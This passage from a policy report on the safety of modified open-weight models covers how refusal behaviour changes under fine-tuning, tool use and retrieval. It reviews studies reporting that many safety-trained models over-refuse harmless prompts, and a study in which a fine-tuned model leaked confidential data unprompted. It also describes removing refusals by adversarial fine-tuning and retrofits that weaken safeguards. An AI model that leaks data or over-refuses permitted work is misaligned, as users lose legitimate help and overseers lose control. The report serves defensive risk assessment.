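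| Harmful code tasks refused | 15.2% → 2.6% | 13.7% → 1.5% | 6.0% → 3.1% |

All three models completed more harmful tasks after training, but fewer refusals don't always explain the increase. On the web tasks, only Llama refused less often. GLM and Qwen refused slightly more often and still completed far more harmful tasks, probably because they had learned to operate websites. The prompt for the web tasks also included an instruction to try not to reject the user's demands, which may explain why two of the models refused so rarely even before training.

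The code results are better evidence of a change in behaviour. Llama's score on harmless tasks stayed the same, while its refusals nearly disappeared and the share of harmful tasks it completed rose by 23 percentage points. Two closed models that the researchers fine-tuned on the code data also completed more harmful tasks. Gemini 2.0 Flash went from 50.2% to 77.8%, and GPT-4o-mini from 30.1% to 42.0%.

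Results from a larger model only partly agree. In *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough*, Dixit (2026) used LoRA to fine-tune Llama 3.3 70B on about 1,000 examples of tool use, then tested whether the model, in a simulated company role, would leak confidential information without being asked.

| Training data | Leaked information |
|---|---|
| None (model as released) | 4.6% |
| ToolACE, a public tool-use dataset | 7.3% |
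| Harmless examples written by Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 11.0% |
| Harmless examples written by Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15.5% |
| Examples with some harmful actions | 24.9% |
| The same examples with the harmful actions removed | 24.6% |

The last two rows suggest that builders can't make a dataset safe just by deleting its harmful steps. But harmless data had a much smaller effect, especially the public dataset that ordinary builders would be most likely to use. None of the harmless datasets increased blackmail, and no version of the model schemed against its operators in separate tests. Dixit used one model and a single prompt per scenario, so the exact rates may not hold elsewhere.

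Refusals can also depend on the kind of output a user requests. *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models* (2026) tested a model on a set of harmful requests about pictures. The model refused 45.7% of the requests when they were questions, but only 4.9% when it had to give the position of something in the picture. Computer-use agents give screen positions all the time, so a developer's chat tests may overestimate how often such an agent will refuse.

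### Adding tools without training

Giving a model tools can make it refuse harmful requests less often, even if its weights don't change. *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* (Takehi, Hachiuma and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 vision-language models on three sets of harmful requests with images, with and without tools for zooming, labelling objects, reading text and running code. Every model failed to refuse more often with the tools, by an average of 5.7 percentage points. The increases ranged from 2.3 points for GPT-5.4 to 12.6 for GLM-5V-Turbo, which went from 38.7% to 51.3%.

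The tools' output seems to matter little. A fake zoom tool that returned the original picture led to nearly the same failure rate as a real one (34.2% and 34.0%). The researchers suggest that tool results push the harmful request further back in the prompt, and that the model shifts to describing what the tools found. Repeating the request and the image just before the final answer reduced failures by 7.6% on average.

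They also found more failures in sessions with more tool calls, but this is weaker evidence. A model that refuses at once has no reason to call a tool, so sessions without tool calls will contain mostly refusals whether or not tool calls cause failures.

Web retrieval has a similar effect. According to *Safety Degradation in AI Agents* (2025), models refused less and gave more biased and harmful answers after retrieving text, even with safety instructions in the prompt. In *Relevance as a Vulnerability* (2026), Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy found that this can happen even when the retrieved page warns against the act in question.

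### Filtered training data and retrieved documents

Some developers try to prevent misuse by keeping hazardous knowledge out of a model from the start. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens. For some of the models, software first removed documents containing at least two terms from a list related to biological threats. The strictest filter removed 8.4% of the main training documents.

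The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on general tests. On biothreat questions where a model could not compare the answer options, they scored no better than chance. They still lacked the knowledge after further training on ordinary Wikipedia text, though the same training quickly undid a competing safeguard called circuit breaking. They also withstood 300 million tokens of training on biothreat-related papers. Filtering therefore protects against accidental damage from retrofits better than refusal training does, at least when the damage comes from changed weights.

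Filtering a model's training data does not stop it from using information in documents included in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of biology papers and asked each one with and without the abstract. The filtered models did well when given the abstract, because they could read the facts they had never learned in training.

A search tool can find documents that the developer removed from the training data, and a longer context window can hold more of them. If a paper is 10,000 tokens long, Llama 2's original window can't hold a whole one, while a 128K window holds 13 and a million-token window holds 104.

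Circuit breaking, which disrupts a model's internal processing of harmful text, stopped models from using the abstracts. But no defence or combination of defences in the study withstood supplied documents and fine-tuning together.

The practical danger is less clear. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person with the same search tool could read the documents without a model. The extra risk depends on whether a filtered model can find the right papers, combine them and turn them into a workable plan. The experiment tested none of these abilities. Each abstract contained the answer, and copying one fact is much easier than combining several. The filtered models were also small, accepted only text and had not been trained to follow instructions. A larger filtered model with vision and tools might do much better.

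Filtering may not work as well elsewhere. Casper and colleagues report that an attempt to use it on gpt-oss was ineffective. They conclude that it can keep a model from learning whole scientific fields, but not from picking up simpler tendencies such as producing toxic text.

### Remedies and their costs

The main remedy for vision retrofits is to train on safety examples that include pictures. VLGuard, a set from Zong and colleagues, has 2,000 images and about 3,000 pairs of instructions and answers. Builders can mix it into the visual training data (it made up 0.3% of the data in LLaVA-1.5's second stage) or train on it afterwards. Training afterwards took less than an hour on two A100s, which would cost under $6 at the rate paid in the weekend gpt-oss project.

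The first three rows below are Zong and colleagues' results for LLaVA-1.5 7B, and the last three are Lee and colleagues' for other models. The two groups used different harmful prompts, but both used XSTest for the harmless questions.

| Remedy | Harmful text prompts answered | Harmful image prompts answered | Harmless questions refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| VLGuard mixed in | 26.5% → 4.0% | 87.5% → 0.9% | 8.8% → 17.6% |
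| VLGuard afterwards, with 5,000 ordinary examples | 26.5% → 6.0% | 87.5% → 0.9% | 8.8% → 19.2% |
| VLGuard afterwards, alone | 26.5% → 0% | 87.5% → 0.5% | 8.8% → 58.4% |
| VLGuard mixed in (Llama 2) | 54.4% → 44.8% | 96.2% → 3.1% | 19.6% → 21.2% |
| VLGuard afterwards, alone (Llama 2) | 54.4% → 0.7% | 96.2% → 0.7% | 19.6% → 73.2% |
| Training on preferred answers (Tulu 2) | 64.7% → 19.5% | 95.4% → 14.0% | 14.4% → 42.0% |

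Safety examples work on images in both studies, but they also make the model refuse more harmless questions. This over-refusal is severe only when builders leave out ordinary examples. Even then, the refusal rate of 73.2% is close to that of the backbone, Meta's Llama 2 chat, which already refused 68.0% of the harmless questions before anyone added vision.

Safety training alone also lowered Llama 2's average score on three image tests from 64.3% to 42.3%. Nearly all of the drop came from one test, MME, where the score fell from 61.2% to 2.0%. MME asks yes/no questions, so a score that low probably means the model had stopped answering yes or no, not that it had lost the ability to interpret images. Lee and colleagues recovered most of the loss by averaging this model's weights with those of a version trained for conversation about images.

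The same examples can do more harm to newer models. *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models* cites a 2026 result that VLGuard raised Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking's refusals of harmless prompts from 21% to 95%. The paper's own safety training kept such refusals to 5.3% or less on its main test data. *Safeguarding Vision-Language Models* (2025) found that VLGuard made InternVL2-8B overcautious but left LLaVA-1.5 as helpful as before, because the training included some of LLaVA's original data. It also describes safety training that changes only the vision encoder and takes about three hours on one A100, which could suit a builder who wants to keep the backbone frozen.

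Safety training can make agents worse at using tools. *The Cold-Start Safety Gap in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that one safety training method cut Qwen3-4B's score on BFCL's multi-turn tasks from 64% to 17% because the model had learned to avoid tool calls. The method's developers had reported little loss, but they had tested it on easier tasks.

Hahm and colleagues' remedy, PING, has the scaffold start each of the agent's responses with a fixed sentence that steers it towards refusing harmful requests, without changing the model's weights. A language model proposes 100 such sentences, and software picks the one that best balances refusals with success on harmless tasks. PING raised refusals by an average of 68 percentage points on web tasks and 45 on code, and lowered success on harmless tasks by about 2 points. Even with PING, Llama 3.1 refused only 35.6% of the harmful code tasks.

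Builders may also avoid some damage by training less. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026), models fine-tuned on insecure code learned the task before they began to misbehave on unrelated questions. For GPT-4o, a lower learning rate removed 76.5% of the misbehaviour and kept 97.7% of the task performance. Insecure code is unusual training data, so these results may not apply to visual or tool training.

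These remedies depend on whoever makes the retrofit. A developer can publish safety examples with its weights and recommend a scaffold, but it can't make anyone use them. A hobbyist who tests only image performance may never notice that the model has stopped refusing harmful requests. Data filtering needs no action from the builder because its effects are already in the released weights, but a builder who adds a search tool can weaken that protection without meaning to.

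## What developers have tested before release and what rules require

Before OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025, it trained harmful versions of the model to find out how dangerous an outsider could make it. Other developers of leading open-weight models have mostly reported tests of the version they published. Some laws and voluntary rules cover modified models, but their compute thresholds are far above what most retrofits use.

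### OpenAI's worst-case study

Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) describe the OpenAI tests in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. Developers had usually measured how often an open model refuses unsafe prompts, which shows only how the released version behaves. Anyone with the weights can train the refusals away or train the model to be better at harmful work, and the researchers did both.

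For its tests of gpt-oss, OpenAI assumed an adversary with skilled staff, good reinforcement learning software, the ability to collect specialist data, and a seven-figure dollar budget for GPU time, but unable to build a similar model from scratch. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, argues that developers often leave such assumptions vague, which makes their tests hard to interpret or compare.

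The team further trained a near-final copy of gpt-oss-120b with the software OpenAI uses to train its own reasoning models. Rewarding the model for complying with unsafe prompts brought its refusal rate close to 0% without lowering its scores on general tests such as GPQA.

The main comparison was with o3, a closed OpenAI model. Under OpenAI's safety policy, a model has "High" capability in biology if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. OpenAI had judged o3 below that level, so a modified gpt-oss that did no better than o3 would probably be below it too.

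### Results in biology

The released gpt-oss could already browse the web. The researchers trained it further on biology questions, letting it use a browser while it reasoned. They then compared the resulting model with o3 and three open models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

| Test | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against o3 | Against the open models |
|---|---|---|
| Tacit laboratory knowledge | One point better | About level with Kimi K2 |
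| Finding errors in published protocols | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1 |
| Long answers about biological threats | Worse | No clear difference |
| Troubleshooting unpublished protocols | Worse | Clearly better |

The released model scored zero on the long-answer test because it refused to answer. The fine-tuned version scored above the experts' baseline of about 20%, so testing only the released model would have badly underestimated what it could do after fine-tuning. The fine-tuned model still scored below the experts' 54% on finding errors in protocols.

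SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, helped run four more tests. On average, the fine-tuned model scored about the same as o3 and 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1 with browsing.

The comparison with other open models probably exaggerates the risk that gpt-oss added, because the researchers did not fine-tune the others. On most of the tests, at least one other open model performed at or near the level of the released gpt-oss without browsing.

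OpenAI had also cut several biology datasets in gpt-oss's pretraining data by about half, but this seems to have had little effect. The closed model o4-mini, whose data had no such cut, performed about the same on biology once the researchers had removed its refusals too.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the fine-tuned model did not reach High capability in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity, according to the *gpt-oss model card*. Wallace and colleagues say the findings contributed to the decision to release the weights.

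### Results in cybersecurity

For cybersecurity, the researchers trained the model on 264 practice challenges, giving it a command line and a browser. Its score on a separate set of professional-level challenges rose by less than the margin of error and stayed below o3's. The researchers also tested models on five simulated computer networks, and none, including o3, succeeded without hints.

They offer several reasons why the training helped so little. The original model had never refused these tasks, so there were no refusals to remove. The fine-tuned model didn't try to browse in 74% of its attempts, and browsing produced something useful in only 4%. Most failures came from the model's general weaknesses as an agent, such as misjudging time limits or giving up too early on a promising approach.

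Other methods added no more than four percentage points. The team tried supervised fine-tuning on successful solutions by a forerunner of o3, and a scaffold that had the model propose several next steps and choose the best one.

An attacker could simply retry. To estimate how much this would help, the researchers fitted a curve to the share of challenges solved within k attempts:

share solved = 1 − (1 − p)^(k^α)

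Here p is the chance that a single attempt succeeds, and α allows for retries that fail for the same reason as earlier ones. If α were 0.5, 100 attempts would be equivalent to only 10 independent ones. The fitted curve reaches 75% of the professional challenges after 367 attempts. That many might be practical for someone searching open-source code for flaws, but would probably attract attention on a live system.

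The weak effect of scaffolding may not apply to newer models. Wallace and colleagues used simple tools, and they mention earlier work in which scaffolds that divided a task among several agents did better. In the 2026 tests of computer-use agents, GLM-5.3-Flash more than doubled its score when it could use a shell and write programs. The tests covered ordinary office tasks, but they show that a scaffold can greatly improve an open model's performance.

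### What the study left out

The researchers never added image input to gpt-oss, which they note "is not multimodal", so their study cannot show how a maliciously fine-tuned version would do with pictures. On a virology test that originally included laboratory pictures, they used only the 101 questions that can be answered without one. Outsiders have since added image input to both sizes of gpt-oss, in one case for about $20.

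It doesn't describe extending the context window or training the model to operate a graphical interface either. The researchers list other ways in which they may have underestimated the model:

- Their training sets were small and covered only some of the relevant skills.
- They did not continue pretraining on the hazardous documents that OpenAI had filtered out.
- Their scaffolds were basic, and they did not combine gpt-oss with other language models.

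OpenAI also left AI self-improvement out of the malicious training, because it thought a little extra fine-tuning was unlikely to add much. For that risk, it tested the released model and the version without refusals.

OpenAI later fine-tuned gpt-oss into gpt-oss-safeguard, which classifies text according to a written policy. In *Technical report Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard*, OpenAI reasoned that the earlier study's worst-case results still applied because the fine-tuning used no additional biological or cybersecurity data.

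That argument is reasonable for a text classifier but would be a poor one for adding vision to a model, because training data with no biology in it could still enable the model to interpret a photograph of a failed experiment.

### What other developers report

Casper and colleagues wrote in 2026 that, to their knowledge, gpt-oss was the only frontier open-weight model with published results from adversarial fine-tuning done before release. Wallace and colleagues cite Google's first Gemma report and Meta's Llama 3 paper as examples of the usual practice of measuring refusals. Meta went further with Llama 3.1, testing it with very long prompts and with search and code tools, but did not change the model's weights in these tests.

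Meta's more recent Muse models started as closed products. The *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report* covers the first one as deployed in the company's assistant, Meta AI. The *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* covers a later version and says that, without mitigations, Meta could not rule out high risk in two domains. If the model were released openly, users could remove those mitigations.

In October 2026, Meta released the weights of Muse Spark Open. Meta says it gave the model additional safety training, found strong safeguards in the risk categories it measured, and determined that the model met Meta's own thresholds for release. Meta doesn't mention adversarial fine-tuning in the announcement, though PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) describes support for supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, the two kinds of training OpenAI used in its study.

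Meta rates its smaller open model, *Muse Glimmer 30B*, as "moderate or lower" in all three of its severe risk areas. It marks the ratings for cybersecurity and loss of control as "inferred", which suggests they come from results on other models.

Among the Chinese developers, Moonshot tested Kimi K2 with automated attacks, and DeepSeek published no refusal results for its image model. Z.ai took more care with GLM-5.3. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) reports that selected security partners evaluated the model in controlled settings before Z.ai widened access. Z.ai published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations.

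The statement by Casper and colleagues probably still held in November 2026. Tse and colleagues, several of whom work at Z.ai, say worst-case testing under adversarial fine-tuning is necessary before an open-weight release. They cite the OpenAI study as their example of such testing for biological and cyber misuse, but describe none for GLM-5.3. Meta has promised a full evaluation report on Muse Spark Open, which could show that the statement no longer holds.

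### Rules on modified models

The main laws and official guidance treat modification in different ways.

| Rule | What it says about modified models | Status |
|---|---|---|
| European Commission guidelines under the EU AI Act | A modifier becomes a provider of the model if the change uses more than a third of the original training compute | Published July 2025; the Act's duties for providers began in August 2025 and the Commission's enforcement powers in August 2026 |
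| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Signatories update their risk report if a model's abilities change materially, for example through further training or new tools | Voluntary; published July 2025 |
| California's SB 53 | A frontier developer publishes a report for a new or substantially modified frontier model | In effect since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Similar duties, after amendments that brought it close to SB 53 | Signed December 2025; takes effect in January 2027 |
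| NIST's draft guidance on misuse risk (AI 800-1) | Advises developers to assess and manage misuse risk before deployment, and includes advice for open models | Voluntary; second draft published January 2025 |

Of the rules in the table, only the EU's specify when an outsider takes on a developer's duties. Tse and colleagues summarise the principle as whether a modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's one-third figure is an indication of such a change, but retrofits use far less compute than that. For Llama 3 8B, a third would be about 430,000 GPU-hours, while Gradient used about 1,590, on slower GPUs, to reach a million-token context window.

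Training a connector for image input also falls far below the threshold, though it gives a text model a new ability. Adding tools through a scaffold uses no training compute. The threshold therefore reflects the effort spent on a modification, but it's a poor measure of how much the modification changes what the model can do.

The Act requires more of original developers, but its full requirements apply only to the most capable models. Open-source models are exempt from some of the documentation duties unless they pose systemic risk, so the exemption does not cover frontier models (Constantin, 2026, *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*). The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. Providers of such models must evaluate them, run adversarial tests and report serious incidents, even if the weights are open.

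Kimi K2.5's joint training, for example, took roughly 2.9 × 10²⁴ operations. Kimi K2's earlier training used about as many tokens, which brings the total to roughly 5.8 × 10²⁴. That is a little over half the EU threshold, although the Commission can also designate models below it. SB 53 sets its threshold at 10²⁶ operations, about 17 times K2.5's total, so a strong open model can fall outside the California law altogether.

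SB 53 counts a developer's later fine-tuning towards the law's compute threshold, but its duties apply only to developers who use, or plan to use, that much compute themselves. Someone who adds vision to another developer's released model would not be covered. The law also requires large developers to explain how they decide whether a modification is substantial enough to require a new report, so each company sets its own test.

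Tse and colleagues write that China's national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, wants model providers and open-source communities to agree on shared rules, warn users about risks, and state prohibited uses. Tse and colleagues consider it unsettled who is responsible when a modified model causes harm.

### Developers' frameworks and retesting triggers

Many AI companies have written their own safety frameworks. Zhang describes these as if-then commitments, in which the company applies certain safeguards or withholds a model if the model's abilities reach a certain threshold. Nearly all published frameworks set thresholds for cyberattacks and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but it is unclear whether companies would keep to them under pressure.

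Meta's *Scaling how we build test advanced AI* says the company's framework applies to both open and closed releases. *Advanced AI Scaling Framework v2* commits Meta to reviewing the framework at least once a year. By October 2026, Meta was using a different name, the Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework, for the standard that Muse Spark Open had met.

The framework by Tse and colleagues, published in November 2026 by Z.ai and the Chinese safety organisation Concordia AI, goes further on modified models. It recommends that developers judge an open model by what a well-resourced outsider with access to the weights could get it to do, and that they set lower danger thresholds for it than for a closed model. A skilled team can remove the safeguards and publish the modified model for people who could not have removed them themselves.

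The framework sorts models into three zones. Developers can release a green-zone model if the risk is broadly acceptable for both the model and its likely modifications, including versions with the refusals removed. A yellow-zone model needs a staged or restricted release, and developers should suspend the release of a red-zone model.

It also proposes "delta evaluation triggers", changes after which a developer should test the affected parts of a model again instead of relying on earlier results:

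- Training data
- Post-training methods
- Model architecture
- Tool use and agent abilities
- Release mode, for example a move from hosted access to open weights

DeepSeek's image version of V4 Flash would have set off at least two of these triggers, since DeepSeek continued the model's training and changed its attention. Adding function calling would set off another. Context length isn't on the list. Extending it by training on long texts would count as a change in training data, but rescaling RoPE without training might not count as a change, even though the longer window can hold hazardous documents or hundreds of examples.

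The framework's triggers for retesting apply to changes that a developer makes. Z.ai should retest if it adds image input to one of its models, but the framework doesn't call for retesting when Baseten adds image input to GLM-5.2. Under the framework, developers should also consider likely modifications before release, and companies that adapt a model need their own risk processes. The framework is voluntary and doesn't specify how large a change must be to count as material.

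## Deciding which modified versions to test before release

A developer can't test every version of a model that outsiders might build, so it has to choose which ones to test. Most developers of open-weight models test very few. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) proposed four ways of evaluating open-weight models and reviewed 37 model families released between the start of 2025 and April 2026. One family had been evaluated in all four ways, and most had been evaluated in none of them.

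### Reasons to test retrofits

Release cannot be undone, and the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) points out that nobody can ensure all existing copies receive a safety update. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) adds that a model that passed its tests can have derivatives that would have failed them. Nobody has to test those derivatives before use, and each generation differs more from the model the developer tested.

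The evidence for that argument is mostly about people removing a model's refusals. A developer can test for this by removing the refusals itself first. The evidence doesn't show that adding vision or tools makes a model dangerous.

Another reason to test modified versions is that some cost little to make. Casper and colleagues note that even if a model withstands thousands of steps of harmful fine-tuning, running those steps may take minutes and cost tens of dollars. They also say it is unclear how much the difficulty of obtaining training data would hinder an attacker. For harmless retrofits such as image input, that difficulty doesn't arise because the data is public.

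A missing ability can also hide a risk. CUA-Master's backbone, for example, could complete almost no long computer tasks before its screen training. It is similarly unclear how well a model could use search tools to find hazardous material that its developers filtered out of its training data. Human experts find answers on the web more easily than non-experts, so a model without knowledge of a field might search it badly. Casper and colleagues know of no direct test of this in large models, and a developer that relies on filtering would need one.

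Even a full set of tests would leave doubt about whether a modified version is safe. Zhang quotes the machine-learning professor David Krueger, who told a Canadian parliamentary committee in February 2026 that current tests can show that a system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe". Developers still have reason to run tests that might reveal a danger.

### Reasons to leave them out

The number of versions to test grows quickly with the number of retrofits. Five retrofits that can each be present or absent give 2⁵ = 32 versions. If each can be absent or applied at one of three strengths, there are 4⁵ = 1,024. Casper and colleagues call exhaustive testing of modifications "computationally prohibitive", since even one ordinary fine-tuning attack can vary in its data, learning rate, number of steps and training algorithm. Nobody yet knows which of these variations a tester needs to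 include.

A developer can avoid testing most combinations of retrofits by testing one version that includes all the affordable ones. If that version is not dangerous, versions with fewer additions probably aren't either. This shortcut fails when retrofits interfere with each other, for example when training on tool calls damages another skill, so it works best with additions that don't change the weights.

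Cost is a fair objection to testing on the scale of OpenAI's gpt-oss study, which assumed an attacker with a seven-figure budget. Under European law, according to RAND's *The Science and Practice of Proportionality in AI Risk Evaluations*, regulators must ensure that evaluations yield useful information about risk without overburdening developers. But many retrofits cost a tiny fraction of the budget OpenAI assumed.

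The most serious objection is that a retrofitted model may add little to what people can already do. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, call the added part marginal risk and set out six steps for estimating it:

1. Name the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources.
2. Describe the risk that exists without open models.
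3. Describe the existing defences.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk.
5. Consider how easily new defences could meet it.
6. State the assumptions and uncertainties.

Suppose the worry is that someone will show a model a photograph of a failed experiment and ask what went wrong. Several open-weight models already accept photographs. If one of them is as good at biology as the new text model, adding a vision connector to the new model gives that person nothing new. Adding web access also gives them nothing new, because people can already use the web without a model.

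Newer evidence weakens the point about web access. Kapoor and colleagues cited two studies from 2024 in which language models gave people no significant advantage over the internet in finding information for biological attacks. Zhang describes a March 2026 trial in which novices using several leading models answered biosecurity questions about four times as accurately as novices using ordinary web search. The trial didn't test laboratory work, but it shows that a model can help a good deal more than a search engine.

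Kapoor and colleagues applied the steps of their framework to seven studies of misuse and found six incomplete. They stress that this doesn't make the studies wrong. It also isn't evidence that the marginal risk is low. They acknowledge that the framework covers only known kinds of misuse and provides no way to weigh the risks of a release against its benefits.

Comparisons with existing models are fair only if those models get the same retrofits, which they did not in the gpt-oss study by Wallace and colleagues. Another weakness is that, as Tse and colleagues warn, a series of releases can raise the total risk substantially even if each one looks acceptable compared with the last.

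Marginal risk is a good guide to how much testing a release needs. Tse and colleagues recommend the most intensive evaluation for open models that surpass the best closed ones, and a simplified one for models well behind. A text model that leads existing multimodal models in biology needs a connector test, because adding vision would create a combination of abilities that nobody has had before. A text model that trails them in every dangerous subject hardly needs one.

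### What makes a retrofit plausible

"Plausible" should mean more than "possible", since an outsider with enough money could retrain the whole model. Cost, skill, time after release, precedent on similar models, and relevance to a named threat help narrow down which modifications are plausible.

Zhang's scheme for describing attackers gives scales for the first three. The thresholds for money and time come partly from records of past attacks.

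| Tier | Money | Time | Technical skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Under $1,000 | Under a day | Writes prompts in existing interfaces |
| 2 | $1,000 to $50,000 | A day to a week | Runs a model independently |
| 3 | $50,000 to $1 million | A week to a month | Builds tools and workflows around a model |
| 4 | $1 million to $10 million | One to six months | Changes a model's weights |
| 5 | Over $10 million | Over six months | Makes breakthroughs that expand what is possible |

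An attacker can fall into a different tier in each column. One of Zhang's examples is a radicalised graduate researcher in microbiology who has months to spend and access to a university laboratory but less than $1,000. Another is a group of five criminals with up to $1 million who want results within a week. The full scheme also covers knowledge of the subject, organisation, and access to equipment.

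Most attackers have had little money. Of forty terrorist plots in Western Europe between 1994 and 2013, nearly all cost less than $50,000 in today's money. OpenAI's seven-figure budget is in tier 4, so it covers far richer attackers.

The test budget should not be based only on the attacker's means, because Zhang's graduate researcher could not train a connector but could download one. A tester therefore needs two profiles, one for the person who misuses the model and one for whoever might build and publish the retrofit. The builder may be a company like Baseten, with no harmful purpose and much more money than the attacker.

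Testing needs a cut-off for how long after release a modification might appear, because almost any modification eventually becomes cheap. One way to set it is by how quickly newer models replace a release. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute reported in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well in cybersecurity as closed models released four to seven months earlier, compared with a gap of six to ten months for most of 2025. At that pace, a retrofit that takes a year to appear will probably compete with newer open models that are better to begin with. Six months is a reasonable period to plan for, although the figures cover only cybersecurity.

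Precedent is the easiest criterion to check. Outsiders have repeatedly added image input to large text-only models, so the developer of another such model should expect the same. A lack of precedent is weaker evidence that a modification won't happen, since every existing modification was once unprecedented.

Developers can rule out the most candidates by checking which ones are relevant to a named threat. Image input matters for laboratory work, where people need help with what they see, and much less for writing malicious code. The developer has to name its threats first, but Zhang found that major open-weight developers such as DeepSeek and MiniMax have published little about the attackers they consider. Of the twelve company policies he surveyed, the most specific description came from Magic, an AI company, which refers to an attacker with the skills of a talented computer science undergraduate,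 three months and $1 million of computing.

### Cheaper substitutes for building every version

Testers can replace each picture in a test with a written description, without modifying the model. The result depends heavily on who writes the description. If an expert writes that a gel shows no band at the expected size, the expert has already done the difficult part, and the test overestimates how well the model would do if it had to notice this itself. A layperson might not mention the missing band, and then the test underestimates the model. Running the test with both kinds of description gives a rough range.

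Delegating vision to a second model, as Morishige did with DeepSeek V4 Flash, takes little more effort. Users can do the same, so testing this setup covers a real retrofit as well as standing in for other ways of adding vision. The results can underestimate how well a model would perform with its own image input, since it wouldn't have to query a second model for each detail. They may also overestimate how well it would perform with a connector on tasks that require exact positions.

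Developers can test a model in a standard scaffold, with a browser and a command line, to represent the many scaffolds that users will write. The results will usually underestimate how well the model performs in the best of those scaffolds. They can also overestimate how well it performs in ordinary use if the developer trained it in the same standard scaffold. Zhang cites work by the AI Security Institute in which larger token budgets led to more success on cybersecurity tasks, so earlier tests with small budgets probably underestimated what models could do.

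Larger budgets are affordable. Suppose an attacker makes 367 attempts at a challenge, the number in OpenAI's cybersecurity estimate. If each attempt produces 43,000 tokens, GLM-5.2's average on a general index, and a million output tokens cost $3, the price Zhang gives for Kimi K2.5, the total for one challenge is

367 × 43,000 × $3 / 1,000,000 ≈ $47

This estimate leaves out the cost of reading prompts, and long attacks would use more tokens. Even so, an attacker in the lowest budget tier could afford hundreds of attempts at a single target, so a test that allows five attempts allows the attacker too few.

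A developer may be able to estimate how a modified version would perform by using results from a sister model, a related model that already has the ability. Wallace and colleagues similarly estimated how much browsing would help a competitor's model, DeepSeek R1, by testing Perplexity Deep Research, a commercial product that apparently runs on R1. The estimate will be too high if the sister model's developer gave it training that outsiders can't afford, and too low if the sister model is smaller or older than the model awaiting release.

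The last substitute is a safety margin. The developer tests the model without the retrofit, adds the gain it expects, and compares the sum with its danger threshold. Published gains vary too much for one margin to suit every case. For example, IBM's tool training helped one model a great deal and another hardly at all on the same test. A margin is least reliable when the score starts near zero, because a single missing ability may be preventing the model from doing everything else. Margins taken from small models may also be too low for larger ones. Tse and colleagues cite evidence that the difference in dangerous ability between a model with safeguards and the same model without them grows with model size.

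### A worked test plan

In a hypothetical example, a developer plans to release a text-only model with about 750 billion weights and a context window of a million tokens. The model leads other open models in biology. The developer names two threats: a novice who wants help with dangerous biological experiments, and a small criminal group that attacks company networks. It assumes that either could spend up to $1 million, and that anyone might publish a retrofit within six months.

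The gains below are the published results from earlier sections. The builders of the connector and the screen training published no costs, so those costs are estimates based on an assumed $3 per GPU-hour, with 16 GPUs for two weeks for the connector and 128 GPUs for 30 days for the screen training.

| Retrofit | Cost to an outsider | Published gain on a similar addition | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
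| Browser and command line | No training; about $1,300 for 10,000 attempts | 29.6 to 64.9 on office tasks, with shell access and programs (GLM-5.3-Flash) | Build |
| Image input with a connector | About $16,000 | From no image input to 55% on MMMU-Pro (GLM-5.2) | Build |
| Training to control a screen | About $280,000 | 0.8 to 36.9 on OSWorld 2.0 (Qwen3.5-27B) | Approximate |
| Image input with full further training | $4 million to $6 million | About 24 points more than a connector on MMMU-Pro (Kimi K2.6) | Approximate |
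| Robot control | About $61,000 with a 7-billion-weight backbone | 12.8% of real tasks completed by the best controller in one comparison | Leave |

The developer first removes the model's refusals, then combines the browser, command line and connector in one version. It also fills the long context window with relevant scientific papers, as a user with a search tool could. Computing for the two retrofits costs less than $20,000, not counting the removal of refusals, staff time or repeated runs.

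To test screen control, the developer gets screen coordinates from a separate grounding model. This setup will underestimate what an agent trained on long tasks could do, but the error matters less here because the criminal group can do most of its work from a command line.

Full image training is beyond the assumed attackers' budget, but another company could pay for it commercially and publish the result. The developer has no sister model with vision, so it uses a margin of 24 points on questions with pictures. It leaves out robot control because neither threat needs a trained robot controller and other backbones would work just as well. Laboratory equipment that a model can operate through ordinary tools belongs in the same category as the browser and command line.

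Before any testing, the developer writes down what would delay the release. Its biology test has 200 questions about failed experiments, half of which include a photograph. Experts average 55%, and the developer sets its limit there. Suppose the combined version answers 55 of the text questions and 40 of the picture questions correctly:

(55 + 40) / 200 = 47.5%

With the margin, the picture score rises from 40 to 64:

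(55 + 64) / 200 = 59.5%

The version the developer built scores below the limit, but the estimate for a better-trained version is above it, so the developer delays the release. The margin used in that estimate is crude, since a gain on MMMU-Pro may not mean an equal gain on laboratory photographs. The developer should use the delay to replace the margin with a measurement, for example by training the image input for longer and checking whether the score is still rising. If a measured score passes 55%, the developer keeps the weights private and can offer the model on its own servers with monitoring.

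Under the cybersecurity rule, the developer delays the release if the new model breaks into more simulated networks than the best existing open model does with the same tools and number of attempts. The developer also compares the new model with the best open model from a year earlier, so that small increases don't add up unnoticed.

### What the assessor should publish

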